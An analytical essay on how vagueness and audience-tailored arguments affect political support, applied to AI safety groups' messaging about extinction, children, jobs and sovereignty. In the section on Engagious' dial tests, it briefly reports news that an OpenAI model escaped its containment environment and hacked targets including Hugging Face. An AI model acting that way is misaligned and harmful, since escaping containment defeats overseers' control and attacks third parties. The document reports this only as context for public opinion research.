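Party labels mattered partly because they changed where people thought a vague candidate stood. Tomz and Van Houweling showed each respondent a vague candidate and asked which position he would actually take. Respondents placed candidates from their own party 0.32 of a step closer to themselves than the middle of the range. In the earlier example, chances of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 move the expected policy by a third of a step, so real partisans were about as optimistic as the voter who changed her mind. (The comparison is rough, because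 the survey asked for a single best guess and not for the chance of each policy.)

People showed little pessimism about the other party's vague candidates, placing them only 0.11 of a step further away than the middle of the range, a difference that may be due to chance. Their guesses about vague candidates with no party label were close to unbiased, so they did not assume that a candidate agreed with them just because the candidate was vague.

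This lopsided optimism could explain why vagueness helped more when candidates had party labels. Vagueness won over seven of the 14 respondents who would otherwise have deserted their own party's candidate, and drove away one of the 100 who would have stayed. The gain of 5.3 points therefore rests on a net change of only six respondents. Among supporters of the other party, vagueness won four votes and lost four.

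Voters may give this benefit of the doubt only to speakers they already like or feel close to. *Too Important to Ignore?* (2022), a conference paper on ambiguity, describes a study by Piston and colleagues in which American voters accepted vagueness much more readily from candidates of their own race. It also describes research by Nasr in which Europeans accepted or punished a party's ambiguity depending on what they already thought of the party.

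### How both sides can expect the same candidate to agree with them

Voters can be optimistic about a vague candidate without being loyal to the candidate's party. *Ambiguous Platforms and Correlated Preferences* (Tolvanen, Tremewan and Wagner, 2021) describes how voters on the left and right can each have good reason to expect such a candidate to agree with them, even if they dislike risk.

In one paper's model, a candidate can commit to a left, centre or right policy, or promise to abandon the centre without saying in which direction. The paper compares this vague promise with the Brexit referendum, in which a vote to leave the European Union was clearly a vote for change but could have led to looser limits on state intervention or to weaker protection for workers.

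Nobody in the model knows whether the left or the right is larger, but candidates come from the same society as voters. A left voter can therefore treat her own view as evidence that the left is larger. If it is, a candidate who rejects the centre probably comes from the left. A right voter reasons the same way and expects such a candidate to come from the right.

To test this, Tolvanen and colleagues replaced political views with coloured balls. One urn held seven white, two black and six grey balls, and another held two white, seven black and six grey. A computer picked an urn at random and used it to assign colours to 15 voters and two candidates. Grey stood for the centre, and everyone saw only their own colour.

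A voter with a white ball knows that she is more likely to get one from the mostly white urn, which therefore has a 7/9 chance of being the one in use. If it is, a candidate who isn't grey has a 7/9 chance of being white, and otherwise a 2/9 chance. If white and black candidates are equally likely to run on the vague promise, the chance that a vague candidate shares her colour is

(7/9) × (7/9) + (2/9) × (2/9) = 53/81, or about 65%.

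A voter with a black ball also calculates a 65% chance that the vague candidate shares their colour. Both voters are reasoning correctly from what they know, although the candidate can't be both colours. Voters earned 15 points if their own colour won, 8 if grey won, and 5 if the opposite colour won. The vague candidate is therefore worth about 0.65 × 15 + 0.35 × 5 = 11.5 points to each white or black voter, compared with 8 for a grey candidate. If all nine white and black voters follow this reasoning, they outvote the six grey voters. When the winner reveals his colour, at least eight of the 15 voters will wish they had elected the grey candidate.

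In Titova's model of targeted advertising, a challenger has to send private messages to persuade voters on both sides that he leans their way. In the model discussed here, one public statement is enough, because voters combine it with private knowledge of their own views.

In the experiment in Vienna, 160 people acted as candidates and 240 as voters, playing 20 rounds for money. In half of the sessions, everyone knew that one of the two candidates was grey and would stay grey. A white or black candidate can beat such an opponent only by being vague, so voters have more reason to believe that candidates of both colours are using the vague promise. As the theory predicts, white and black voters chose the vague candidate over a grey one more often in these sessions (63% of the time) than when both candidates' colours were unknown (54%).

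The majorities are weaker evidence than they look, because a voter who ignored the urns and thought the vague candidate equally likely to be white or black would still expect 10 points from him and only 8 from the grey candidate. Many people could therefore have voted for him without inferring anything from their own colour. Tolvanen and colleagues set the payments this way to offset people's dislike of risk, and rely on the difference between the two kinds of session.

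That difference came almost entirely from people who had done well in a separate strategy game. Their support for the vague candidate rose from 51% to 73% when the opponent was known to be grey, while everyone else's barely changed. Voters also need to understand correlation to learn anything from their own colour, but those who understood it chose the vague candidate only slightly more often than those who didn't when the opponent was known to be grey (67% versus 61%), and the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

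Tolvanen and colleagues suggest afterwards that voters may overestimate how many people are like them, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. The American respondents showed no such bias when they guessed the positions of unlabelled candidates. This may be because they had only three neighbouring points to choose from, or because people need to know something about a candidate before they feel that he is like them. Real campaigns provide many such cues. Tolvanen and colleagues mention coded religious language, which the intended listeners may take as a sign that the speaker is one of them, while everyone else hears nothing unusual.

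### Parties that try to appeal to everyone

Evidence on whole parties is more realistic but harder to interpret. In what Somer-Topcu calls the broad-appeal strategy, a party tries to persuade groups with different ideologies that it would represent each of them best. Tolvanen and colleagues report that her 2015 study of European parties found that the strategy increased support, but that Rogowski and Tucker found in 2018 that a wide appeal reduced it. Other political scientists cite Lo, Proksch and Slapin's 2016 work on election manifestos as evidence that ambiguous language, used carefully, can broaden a party's appeal.

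Tolvanen and colleagues think their model can reconcile the conflicting results, because in it the success of a broad appeal depends on the opponent, how polarised voters are and what they believe about the candidates. The studies may also have measured different things. Rogowski and Tucker's title refers to "ideologically unpredictable candidates", but a candidate can be hard to predict while being precise about every issue, for example by wanting much higher taxes and much stricter immigration rules. *Too Important to Ignore?* equates broad appeals with ambiguity, but a party can also appeal broadly by making a definite promise to each group, and it may then face the penalty for narrow appeals that Hersh and Schaffner found.

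The effect of vagueness on votes is also hard to isolate because parties tend to be vaguer when voters disagree. Bräuninger and Giger found that European parties' manifestos were more ambiguous where voters' preferences diverged more, and Han found that parties blurred issues on which their own supporters disagreed. Comparing vague parties with clear ones therefore partly means comparing divided parties with united ones. A divided party that is vague and loses votes might have lost even more by picking a side.

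In *Everything to everyone? Not when you are internally divided*, a reply to Somer-Topcu, Lehrer and Lin found that the success of a broad appeal depends on how divided voters think the party is. If they and Han are both right, the parties with the strongest reason to be vague may benefit least from vagueness once the public has noticed their internal quarrels.

### When voters care about the issue

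Tomz and Van Houweling tested one issue, and their respondents did not say how much it mattered to them. *Too Important to Ignore?* varies the issue and measures its importance to each voter. In March 2021, 1,869 Dutch adults considered six proposals, including raising the minimum wage, banning factory farming, admitting more refugees and holding a referendum on membership of the European Union. Each respondent received 36 credits to use on votes for or against the proposals. The credits used on a proposal equalled the square of the votes cast on it, so two votes used four credits and three used nine. A respondent who felt strongly about one issue therefore had little left for the others. The number of votes a respondent cast on a proposal measured how much that issue mattered to them.

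Respondents then made ten choices between pairs of fictional candidates from real Dutch parties. Each candidate was quoted on every proposal, either supporting it, opposing it or leaving the matter open. On important and unimportant issues alike, candidates who agreed with the respondent did best, vague candidates came second and those who disagreed did worst. On issues that respondents spent no votes on, vague candidates did almost as well as those who agreed, but on the issues that mattered most to respondents, they fell roughly halfway between those who agreed and those who disagreed.

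A candidate who faces a divided public cannot agree with everyone, so the useful comparison is between being vague to all voters and taking the side of some. Let *A*, *D* and *V* be the chances that a voter chooses a candidate who agrees with her, disagrees with her or is vague. If a share *a* of voters hold the position that the candidate would take, taking it wins more support than vagueness when

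*a* > (*V* − *D*) / (*A* − *D*).

As an invented example, if the three chances are 60%, 40% and 51%, the candidate should take a side when more than 55% of voters are on it. In the Dutch data, the threshold was about 80% for issues voters did not care about and about 55% for the most important ones.

A threshold of 55% suggests a milder conclusion than the paper's subtitle, which says that ambiguity and broad appeals "fail" as issues become more important. Even on the most important issues, a candidate facing an evenly divided public did slightly better by being vague. Vagueness had its greatest relative advantage on the least important issues, but there, whether a candidate was vague hardly mattered, because voters were not much less likely to choose a candidate who disagreed with them.

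The formula also assumes that people on both sides care equally. In another invented example, a clear position raises a party's support by 13 points among the 40% of voters who care about an issue and lowers it by 3 points among the other 60%. The party gains 3.4 points overall, even though most voters oppose its position. The paper therefore combines respondents' actual opinions with their votes. It estimates that a party seeking support from the whole Dutch electorate should have been vague about the European Union, factory farming and refugees, and clear about climate change, the minimum wage and whether schools may denounce being gay.

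Which clear position works better also depends on whose support a party wants. Opposing more refugees did better than supporting more refugees with the electorate as a whole, but worse among people who thought well of the Social Democrats. Vagueness did better than either position in both groups.

Voters who cared about an issue also seem to have been less likely to assume that a vague candidate agreed with them. Voters who cared little about an issue thought a vague candidate agreed with them as much as one who stated their position. Those who had used five votes on it rated the vague candidate 0.4 points less close to them than a candidate who agreed, and a candidate who disagreed 1 point less close. The paper estimates that these perceptions account for about a quarter of the disadvantage of being vague, and attributes the rest to dislike of unclear answers. It did not use the answers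 to a direct survey question about clarity, because respondents seem to have understood a "clear" candidate as one who shared their position.

These results fit Page's view that vagueness works best on issues people aren't thinking about, but the paper did not randomly vary how important an issue was to respondents. People who care intensely about factory farming may differ in other ways, such as knowing more about politics. The respondents came from an online panel that matched the Dutch population in education, age, income and gender but was not a random sample. Party made no difference to how they reacted to vagueness, which contradicts Tomz and Van Houweling's result. The paper warns that buying votes on six issues may have made respondents think more about policy, and less about party, than they normally would.

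### How much vagueness, and who points it out

The vague candidates in Tomz and Van Houweling's experiment made statements that could fit any of three positions out of seven. To see whether this was realistic, they asked 983 Americans in 2008 to mark every position that Barack Obama's and John McCain's statements on government services could cover. Of those who had heard the candidates discuss the issue, about half marked a single point, and most of the rest marked two or three. They also examined proposals on tax levels from that campaign's debates. About 48% were specific, 41% gave a direction without an amount, and only 1% gave no direction.

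Candidates may avoid total vagueness because voters would reject it, but the experiment did not test such a candidate and so cannot confirm this. Rejection would make sense for a voter whose losses grow with the square of the distance between her position and the candidate's, since the variance is six times as large for a candidate who might do anything as for one who leaves three positions open. A voter who already likes the candidate and assumes that he agrees with her would have less reason to reject him.

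The kind of ambiguity also matters. According to *Too Important to Ignore?*, an experiment by Nasr found that vague statements were the most successful. Arguing for both sides also worked, but changing position was likely to backfire, as was attacking opponents instead of taking a stance.

Opponents can also attack a candidate for being vague. In the 1984 Democratic primaries, Gary Hart benefited from being vague until Walter Mondale asked him in a televised debate, "Where's the beef?" Some candidates defend their vagueness. When debate moderators pressed Hillary Clinton in 2007 on whether she would raise the cap on payroll taxes, she said it would be a mistake to start negotiating before there was a bipartisan process. Tomz and Van Houweling described their vague candidates in deliberately neutral words, so their results don't measure the effect of attacks like Mondale's or defences like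 Clinton's.

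## What AI safety groups say to different audiences, and how those arguments test

Most of the speakers in these experiments are fictional candidates. Groups that campaign for AI laws are real and publish much of what they say, so anyone can compare the arguments they make to different audiences. Some groups lead with the risk of extinction, others with harm to children or job losses, and at least one large group uses several of these arguments to support several policy requests.

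### One institute, several arguments

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a think tank founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from "extreme large-scale risks". In March 2026 it announced the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a list of 33 principles. According to the institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), a coalition of faith groups, unions, conservative media figures and progressive organisations drafted the text in a series of workshops. The principles include a ban on legal personhood for AI, labels that tell people whether they are dealing with a bot, and criminal liability for executives responsible for certain serious harms.

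Nobody quoted in the release mentions extinction. Anthony Aguirre, who runs FLI, says that AI companies have harmed children and are about to eliminate jobs and concentrate power among a few billionaires. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies says AI should serve the family and the American worker. The principle closest to FLI's founding concern, that humanity must remain in control of AI, was the most popular in polling on the declaration, with 83% of Americans agreeing. A principle against companies exploiting children through emotional attachment came second, with 77%.

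People can agree that humans should stay in control for different reasons, such as fear of extinction or not wanting software to decide who gets a mortgage. This resembles Page's account of vague candidates, who talk about goals that nearly everyone shares. But the declaration also contains specific requests, and all its supporters endorsed the same public text, so each group can see what the others have asked for. The supporters include the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, a teachers' union and the head of an evangelical association.

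FLI's other work varies more. The table lists four projects that appear on its website.

| Audience | What the message emphasises | What FLI wants |
|---|---|---|
| Unions, churches, parents' groups and political activists | Children, jobs, human control and concentrated power | The 33 principles |
| Florida families, through state agencies | Harm from AI companion apps | Training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm |
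| Television and online audiences in five states | Effects of AI that Americans already feel | Federal and state safety rules |
| Scientists, faith leaders, politicians and artists | The danger of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people | A prohibition on superintelligence |

These requests are compatible, since a government could ban superintelligence and also collect reports about companion apps, but they differ greatly in ambition. A Florida mother who fills in the form may not know that the institute behind it wants to prohibit a whole class of technology. If she finds out, she may wonder whether her child's safety was the institute's main reason for coming to Florida.

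The advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, has a budget of up to $8 million and began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. All five states elect a senator in November 2026, but Hardin says the aim is to take the debate beyond Washington and Silicon Valley and does not mention the elections.

### Campaigns that lead with extinction

For years, people worried about extinction from AI mostly avoided making their case to the public. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes an "inside game" in which they took jobs at AI companies, in government or at think tanks and argued for caution from there.

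ControlAI, a campaign group that began in Britain, tells legislators directly that AI could cause human extinction. It asks the British government for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. With a team of three, it persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly. That is impressive for an argument that does badly in most message tests, but the two kinds of evidence are hard to compare. A legislator can spend half an hour questioning the person making the argument, while a survey respondent usually reads a few sentences. ControlAI also didn't try arguments about children or jobs on a comparison group of legislators, so a different argument might have persuaded more of them.

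PauseAI makes much the same argument at street protests and asks governments to pause the development of the most powerful systems. Its appeal to supporters is titled *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. About 300 people came to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. Critics of the extinction frame contrast this with a petition against a data centre in one small Pennsylvania town, which collected more than 1,800 signatures. But signing a petition takes much less time than joining a march, so the comparison is weak evidence of which argument is stronger.

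Other campaigners keep the extinction message but change who delivers it, which Druckman would call tailoring the source. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports on a gathering in Berkeley, California, for online creators who normally make videos about subjects such as romance novels, climate change and tech tips. They got advice on telling their followers that rogue AI could wipe out humankind. Viewers who trust a creator's taste in novels may also listen to that person about AI, but they may wonder why the subject has changed.

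Some people who worry about AI safety do not want a popular movement. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues that advocates are "summoning spirits" they cannot control. If he is right, a group might choose an argument that attracts many supporters and then find that they want a different law than the group does.

### Other motives, and advertisements about other things

Many organisations that campaign on AI have no particular interest in extinction. Avaaz, an online campaign network that also works on many other issues, opens its petition *Towards a Better and Safer AI* with the death of a 16-year-old whose parents say ChatGPT helped him plan his suicide. The petition then covers jobs, the environment and people's ability to know what is real. There is no reason to think Avaaz is hiding a concern about extinction behind these issues. The same goes for the unions and family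 organisations that endorsed the Pro-Human declaration, whose members worried about wages and children long before they worried about AI.

A coalition can therefore use several frames without any of its members being insincere. Outsiders may struggle to tell such a coalition from a single group that adopts whichever concern is popular, especially if the group worried about extinction also pays for the advertisements.

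Groups trying to influence AI policy can even fund election advertisements that don't mention AI. In 2026 the AI industry and its critics both had super PACs, which are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Safe to Say, a newsletter that supplies talking points to supporters of AI regulation, claims that two competing AI super PACs spent $175 million on the 2026 primaries without running one advertisement about AI. The claim is sweeping and comes from one side of the debate, so it needs checking against the advertisements themselves.

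If this is even roughly true, the safety-aligned committee was trying to elect sympathetic politicians by talking about whatever would get them elected, rather than framing AI policy for voters. A voter who learned who had paid for an ad on another issue might well feel misled about its purpose, even though the ad made no false statement about AI.

### What "sovereignty" refers to

Sovereignty arguments are much rarer than arguments about children or jobs. The word has several meanings, but in Britain it usually means national independence. Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass*, which draws on a survey of 2,911 adults in December 2025, identifies voters who lean toward the right-wing party Reform UK, rely more on traditional media and hold stronger views on national sovereignty and children's safety. Diffusion.Au warns that advocates whose networks are mostly urban and online may not be designing messages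 for these voters. So there is an audience for a sovereignty argument about AI, but this doesn't show that anyone has presented such an argument to them.

In the United States, the nearest equivalent is rivalry with China. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that, in focus groups in July and August, conservatives worried more than liberals that other countries, especially China, would get control of AI chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men also feared that American rules would do nothing to restrain China. Concern for national power led most of these men to support a binding international agreement, even though it would limit the United States too.

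American campaigns also appeal to self-government on a smaller scale. The script Engagious tested asked for states to be free to pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing, and for citizens to have more say over data centres. The Pro-Human declaration applies the idea to machines, demanding human control over them. A Briton who wants independence from American technology companies and an American who wants to stay ahead of China may both like the word "sovereignty" but would probably want different laws.

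### Which harms move people to act

Polls show widespread support for regulating AI, but few people do anything about it. Several organisations have therefore tested which harms would move people to act.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children mobilised people most, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The Centre for Future Generations summarises three possible reasons: people avoid thinking about death; they underestimate exponential growth, so warnings about future AI seem exaggerated; and extinction has no obvious connection to their own lives, whereas most people have a job or know a child. These explanations are plausible, but a ranking of messages can't show which is correct.

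Seismic separately surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries and described five audiences, totaling about 100 million people, that respond to different concerns. The audiences shared some worries. About 60% of people worried about AI replacing human relationships, and 70% wanted humans to stay in control of decisions.

As in Tappin's experiments, dividing people into audiences is worthwhile only if tailored messages beat the best single message. A campaign can drop from its general leaflet any theme that comes last in every group. If jobs and children also come first in most groups, the campaign could tell everyone about both and lose very little, with no risk of one audience finding out that another had been told something different.

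Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a larger test in March 2026. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults in a preregistered trial, meaning that the researchers had committed to their plans in advance. Participants read about AI harms and then said how willing they were to act. Campaigners quote these scores from its index of mobilisation:

| Harm | Score |
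|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

Environmental harm scored exactly 100, probably because the top of the scale was set to the highest-scoring harm. If so, its score shows only that it came first. Extinction came last but still scored 14, so zero must stand for something else, perhaps people who read about no harm at all. The scores alone therefore don't establish that environmental harm is seven times as mobilising as extinction.

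Suppose that this is how the index works and that it measures only petition signatures. If 20% of people sign without reading about any harm and 30% sign after reading about the environment, then a score of 14 means that about 21.4% sign after reading about extinction. The gap between the two messages is nearly nine percentage points, which would matter to any campaign. If the two starting figures are 25% and 28%, the same scores imply a gap of under three points. (All these percentages are invented.)

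The trial might not have been able to detect a gap that small. Social Change Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, described eight planned versions of the survey. If the group kept to that plan, each version had about 430 readers, and a difference of less than about six percentage points in the share who signed could easily be chance. The proposal also lists several outcomes, including people's intentions and actions such as joining a campaign group. An index that combines them may be more precise than signatures alone, but its scores would be even harder to convert into numbers of people.

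More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence of support than a stated intention. But signing a general petition at the end of a survey takes almost no effort and doesn't commit anyone to a particular law. Someone who signs because data centres use too much water may have little interest in licences for advanced AI.

Extinction did worst in both tests. The results differed more on what did best, partly because the tests offered people different choices. Children were among the leading themes in the Seismic test, while the relationships category in the British trial also covered adults. How much an issue worries people is also a poor predictor of whether they will act on it. Seismic found that people worried most about the replacement of human relationships, ahead of job loss, but harm to relationships scored well below job loss in the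 British trial.

### When catastrophe becomes believable

The poor results for extinction arguments come mostly from short messages to people who had given the idea little thought. Engagious tried building up to the argument instead. In July and August 2026, it held two rounds of dial tests with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about each moment of a script.

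The plan was to start with problems people already recognised, such as jobs, children and privacy, and use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risks. This didn't work well enough in the first round. The script supported its warning about catastrophe with statements by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

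Before the second round, news broke that an OpenAI model had escaped the closed environment meant to contain it and hacked targets including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with this story. Most respondents hadn't heard it, and many were horrified. They stopped treating future dangers as scaremongering, and the full script now worked with both sexes and both ideologies.

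A real example probably helped, but the tests can't show how much. The second script also included an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it said that AI dehumanises people instead of that it makes them dumber. Engagious did not randomly assign people to the old or new version, and it does not report dial scores or the number of participants. Its remarks about the "miraculous claims" in the script it tested for the other side suggest that it was not neutral.

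Respondents in the first round also supported all six proposed policies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe: government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports, a "kill switch", tighter export controls on chips, freedom for states to legislate, and more local say over data centres. This finding matters more for a group deciding which arguments to use, because a group that wants only these policies may not need to convince anyone about extinction. It would still need to make that case for a ban on superintelligence, which is harder to justify by pointing to electricity bills or homework.

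Conservatives also responded better to specific measures than to "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Liberals liked the measures too, but some doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently. Specific proposals therefore seem to have helped with conservatives for a reason unrelated to the four frames.

People can also change their minds about extinction when they hear the argument at length. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk and two-sided conversation. The median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI, if its development went unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who already knew more about the subject changed their estimates less. The audience was not typical, since its members had chosen to attend and their median estimate was already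 high before the event. The survey also couldn't show whether the change lasted.

By September 2026, warnings of extinction had become much more prominent. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports a poll in which almost one in four British adults said they had cut down on AI or stopped using it because of such warnings. In answer to a separate question, 37% wanted to pause the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards existed, and 18% wanted to stop developing them altogether. People are not very good at explaining their own behaviour, and the poll had no comparison group that had missed the news. Even so, a March ranking of messages may already be out of date.

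### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics also object that the extinction frame draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions. If they are right, a group that warned scientists about extinction would weaken its own case to parents and workers.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Participants worried much more about immediate risks than catastrophic ones, whichever headlines they saw.

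This is good evidence that people can worry more about one danger of AI without worrying less about the others. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A legislature has limited time for debate, so a bill about catastrophic risk could displace one about biased hiring software even if every voter cared about both.

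Hoes and Gilardi's result is also weak evidence of how a group's own supporters would react. The participants read headlines that presented a danger as news, not appeals from an organisation that had recently told them something different.

### The complaint about testing messages

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur who opposes much of this regulation, criticises this kind of message testing in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter to his readers. He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them, but he objects to organisations that survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI". His example is a large British study, evidently Social Change Lab's, which he summarises as finding that messages about extinction had largely failed while those about warfare and the environment did better. He therefore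 expects a flood of arguments about warfare and the environment.

He is right about the purpose of the research. In its proposal on Manifund, Social Change Lab promised evidence on mobilisation that AI safety campaigners and their funders could "use immediately". It aimed to find three to five concerns and framings that would make people more willing to act. The organisation had also argued publicly for a movement in a Waging Nonviolence article (2025), calling for people who could explain AI threats "in human terms and move us to act".

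Advocates can reply that choosing which true concern to lead with is ordinary communication. A doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking may talk about the patient's grandchildren instead of his arteries, and few people would call that propaganda. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* is also open about the wider concern. It advises campaigners to talk about something else, but it lists loss of control and human extinction among the risks that need sensible policies.

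Critics of AI are not the only people who test messages. In *Persuasion with Precision: Winning the AI Argument in the UK*, a report for the business consultancy Teneo, Van Riel, Cass and Shepherd (2026) used a randomised trial to see which arguments about AI changed British adults' attitudes. Safe to Say tells its readers, "The other side tests its messaging. You should too."

This answers only part of Ng's complaint, because he also accuses campaigners of exaggeration. He says the public thinks data centres do far more environmental damage than they do, and that companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. The advocates' defence covers only true concerns, so it fails wherever he is right about the facts. Message tests can make this problem worse because they score messages by how much they move people, and a false or inflated claim may well score higher than a careful one.

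The doctor's case also differs from the campaigner's because the patient knows the doctor wants him to stop smoking, and he benefits whichever reason persuades him. A parent who signs a petition about chatbots may not know that the group hopes to use her support for a much larger restriction on AI. An appeal about children is easier to defend if the policy the group is actually requesting would protect them.

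Ng says he judges campaigners partly by whether they hold a consistent position or promote whatever seems likely to sway the public at the time. Nobody has measured whether ordinary people judge AI groups the same way. The British trial, the Seismic test and the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi all compared reactions to different harms, but none showed people the same group making one argument to them and a different one to somebody else. Engagious came closest, since its respondents heard about children, jobs and catastrophe from a single source, but as steps in one continuous story.

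## What the voter studies predict for AI safety groups

Voter experiments measure how much support a speaker loses. An advocacy group mainly wants support for a law, which could stay just as popular even if the group's reputation suffers. A candidate can't separate his reputation from support for his election, because voters who distrust him can only show it by voting against him. Whether the findings apply to advocacy groups therefore depends on how much people's opinion of a group affects their opinion of the laws it supports.

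### A speaker without a party or an office

Party labels shaped many of the earlier results. Born-again Christians rewarded a promise to religious conservatives only when a Republican made it, and Americans gave vague candidates the benefit of the doubt mainly when they shared a party. A group with no party label gets neither advantage, but it also avoids automatic hostility from the other party's supporters. It can lose that protection by taking sides in an election. *How interest groups influence public opinion* (Dür, 2018) describes a study by Arceneaux and Kolodny in which a liberal group's endorsement of a Democratic candidate made Republicans less likely to support that candidate.

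Groups also don't hold office. A member of Congress is supposed to represent a whole district, so a promise to work for unions makes other constituents wonder whether he will neglect them. People don't expect a children's charity to represent pensioners. Outsiders may still dislike the policies that a group's promise implies, but they have less reason to fear neglect, so the penalty for a narrow appeal should be smaller.

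Most AI safety groups are also little known. In *A Source Like Any Other?*, Jungherr, Wuttke and colleagues (2021) argue that interest groups typically have a low public profile, so most people are unlikely to have strong attitudes toward them. This makes the candidate experiments more useful here, because nobody had heard of the fictional Williams either. Obscurity may even help a group. Dür cites Weber and colleagues, who argue that some groups persuade people because they have no reputation and their political motives are unclear. A newspaper profile that explained those motives could remove the advantage.

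Legislators and journalists are a harder audience because they may see everything a group publishes. Cruz's survey experiment found that Chilean politicians were more sceptical of interest groups as sources, but that information from these groups influenced them no less. This is encouraging for advocates, although a politician who accepts a group's facts may react differently after learning that the group told a rival party something else.

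### Experiments with organisations as speakers

Researchers have run far fewer experiments on organisations than on candidates. The ones described here vary an organisation's arguments, name or partners, but participants never see the same organisation tell another audience something different.

Dür's experiments separate the effect of an argument from the effect of the group making it. In early 2015 he surveyed 6,826 people in France, Germany and Britain about a proposed trade agreement between the European Union and the United States. Some read a vague argument, for example that the agreement would benefit the economy, and others read a precise one, for example that it would create 150,000 jobs. Dür attributed the arguments to unnamed supporters or opponents, to business associations, or to the environmental groups Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth.

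About 40% of people who read no argument supported the agreement. The precise argument in favour raised support to 46%, and the precise argument against lowered it to 19%. Naming the source made no reliable difference. People's trust in the named group also mattered little, though people who strongly distrusted their country's main business association became slightly less favourable when they saw its name.

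In his second experiment, 4,001 people in Germany and Spain learned only that a certain organisation supported or opposed the 2015 Paris climate agreement, and saw no arguments. Some pairings were surprising, such as Friends of the Earth opposing the agreement. The organisation's name again had little effect.

Hartmann, Stuckatz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Can interest groups shape public opinion?* (2026), which tested messages on 9,000 people in Germany and Britain. The messages supported either subsidies for electric cars or a carbon tax. For the subsidies, an anonymous flyer raised support about as much as a message from Greenpeace, and Greenpeace did no better when it joined businesses and trade unions in a coalition. Only videos increased stated support for the carbon tax, but an endorsement from Greenpeace alone made people more willing to send the responsible minister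 a supportive letter. A group's name may therefore matter more when a policy costs people money and the group wants them to act.

These results suggest that a broad coalition, like the one behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration, may not persuade the public any better than a single group, though it may still impress politicians. Hartmann and colleagues note that, outside experiments, larger and more diverse coalitions tend to get more of the policies they want. They also found that endorsements raised people's estimates of public support for a policy by roughly 7 to 12 percentage points, and endorsements might affect legislators' estimates in the same way.

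The closest experiment to AI policy is a Danish field experiment reported in *Are citizens responsive to interest groups?*, by Junk and Rasmussen. They worked with Denmark's largest consumer organisation, which sent material about the privacy risks of smart televisions and watches to a representative sample of over 5,000 people. The researchers measured the views of about 3,700 of them before and after. The material didn't make people more worried about the issue, but it made them more likely to say they would check a product's privacy policy before buying it. The material worked better when it carried only the consumer organisation's logo than when it also carried the logo of an association of IT professionals.

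If names matter this little, a group that damages its reputation may not much reduce support for the law it backs. But the experiments gave participants no reason to distrust the speaker. A reader who ignores Greenpeace's name on an ordinary flyer might pay attention to it after reading that Greenpeace had hidden its main reason for sending the flyer.

### When one message gives several reasons

A group that gives everyone all its reasons at once could avoid accusations of telling people different things, but it may persuade fewer of them. In *Mixed reasons, missed givings*, Feiler, Tost and Grant (2012) found that combining two kinds of reasons can reduce donations. An American university emailed 8,000 former students who had never donated to it. One version said that giving makes alumni feel good, another said it would help students and staff, and the other two gave both reasons, in different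 orders. Among people who opened the email, 6.5% donated after reading one reason and 3.0% after reading two.

Only 46 people donated, so the estimate is imprecise. Another problem is that open rates ranged from 10.8% to 14.2% across versions, a wider spread than chance would normally produce if nobody could see the reasons before opening the email. Counting every email sent avoids this problem. By that count, 30 of 4,000 people donated after one reason and 16 of 4,000 after two. Mixing the reasons still nearly halved donations, but the difference is close to what chance could explain.

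Two smaller experiments help explain the result. In the first, with 159 students, combining a selfish reason with an unselfish one lowered stated willingness to give from 4.5 to 3.8 on a seven-point scale, while two reasons of the same kind did no harm. In the second, with 88 students and a children's charity, mixed reasons made people more aware that someone was trying to persuade them, and that awareness made them resist. Feiler and colleagues suggest that a mixed message looks designed for several audiences at once.

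This implies that some combinations are safer than others for the licensing group. "Protect your job and save humanity" mixes self-interest with concern for others, so it might do worse than either half alone. "Protect children and save humanity" appeals to concern for others twice, although parents thinking of their own children may hear "protect children" as an appeal to self-interest. However, the evidence comes from requests for money, and people may be less suspicious of a request to support a law.

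### New language and old supporters

Groups can also describe the same policy in the moral language of a new audience. *Moral reframing increases support for economically progressive candidates* (2023) reports two experiments that presented 4,138 Americans with a presidential candidate who had a left-wing economic platform. He defended it either with equality and social justice or with patriotism, family and respect for tradition. Support for him was about four points out of 100 higher when he used the second set of values, and about ten points higher among conservatives. How left-wing his platform was mattered less, with only small and inconsistent effects.

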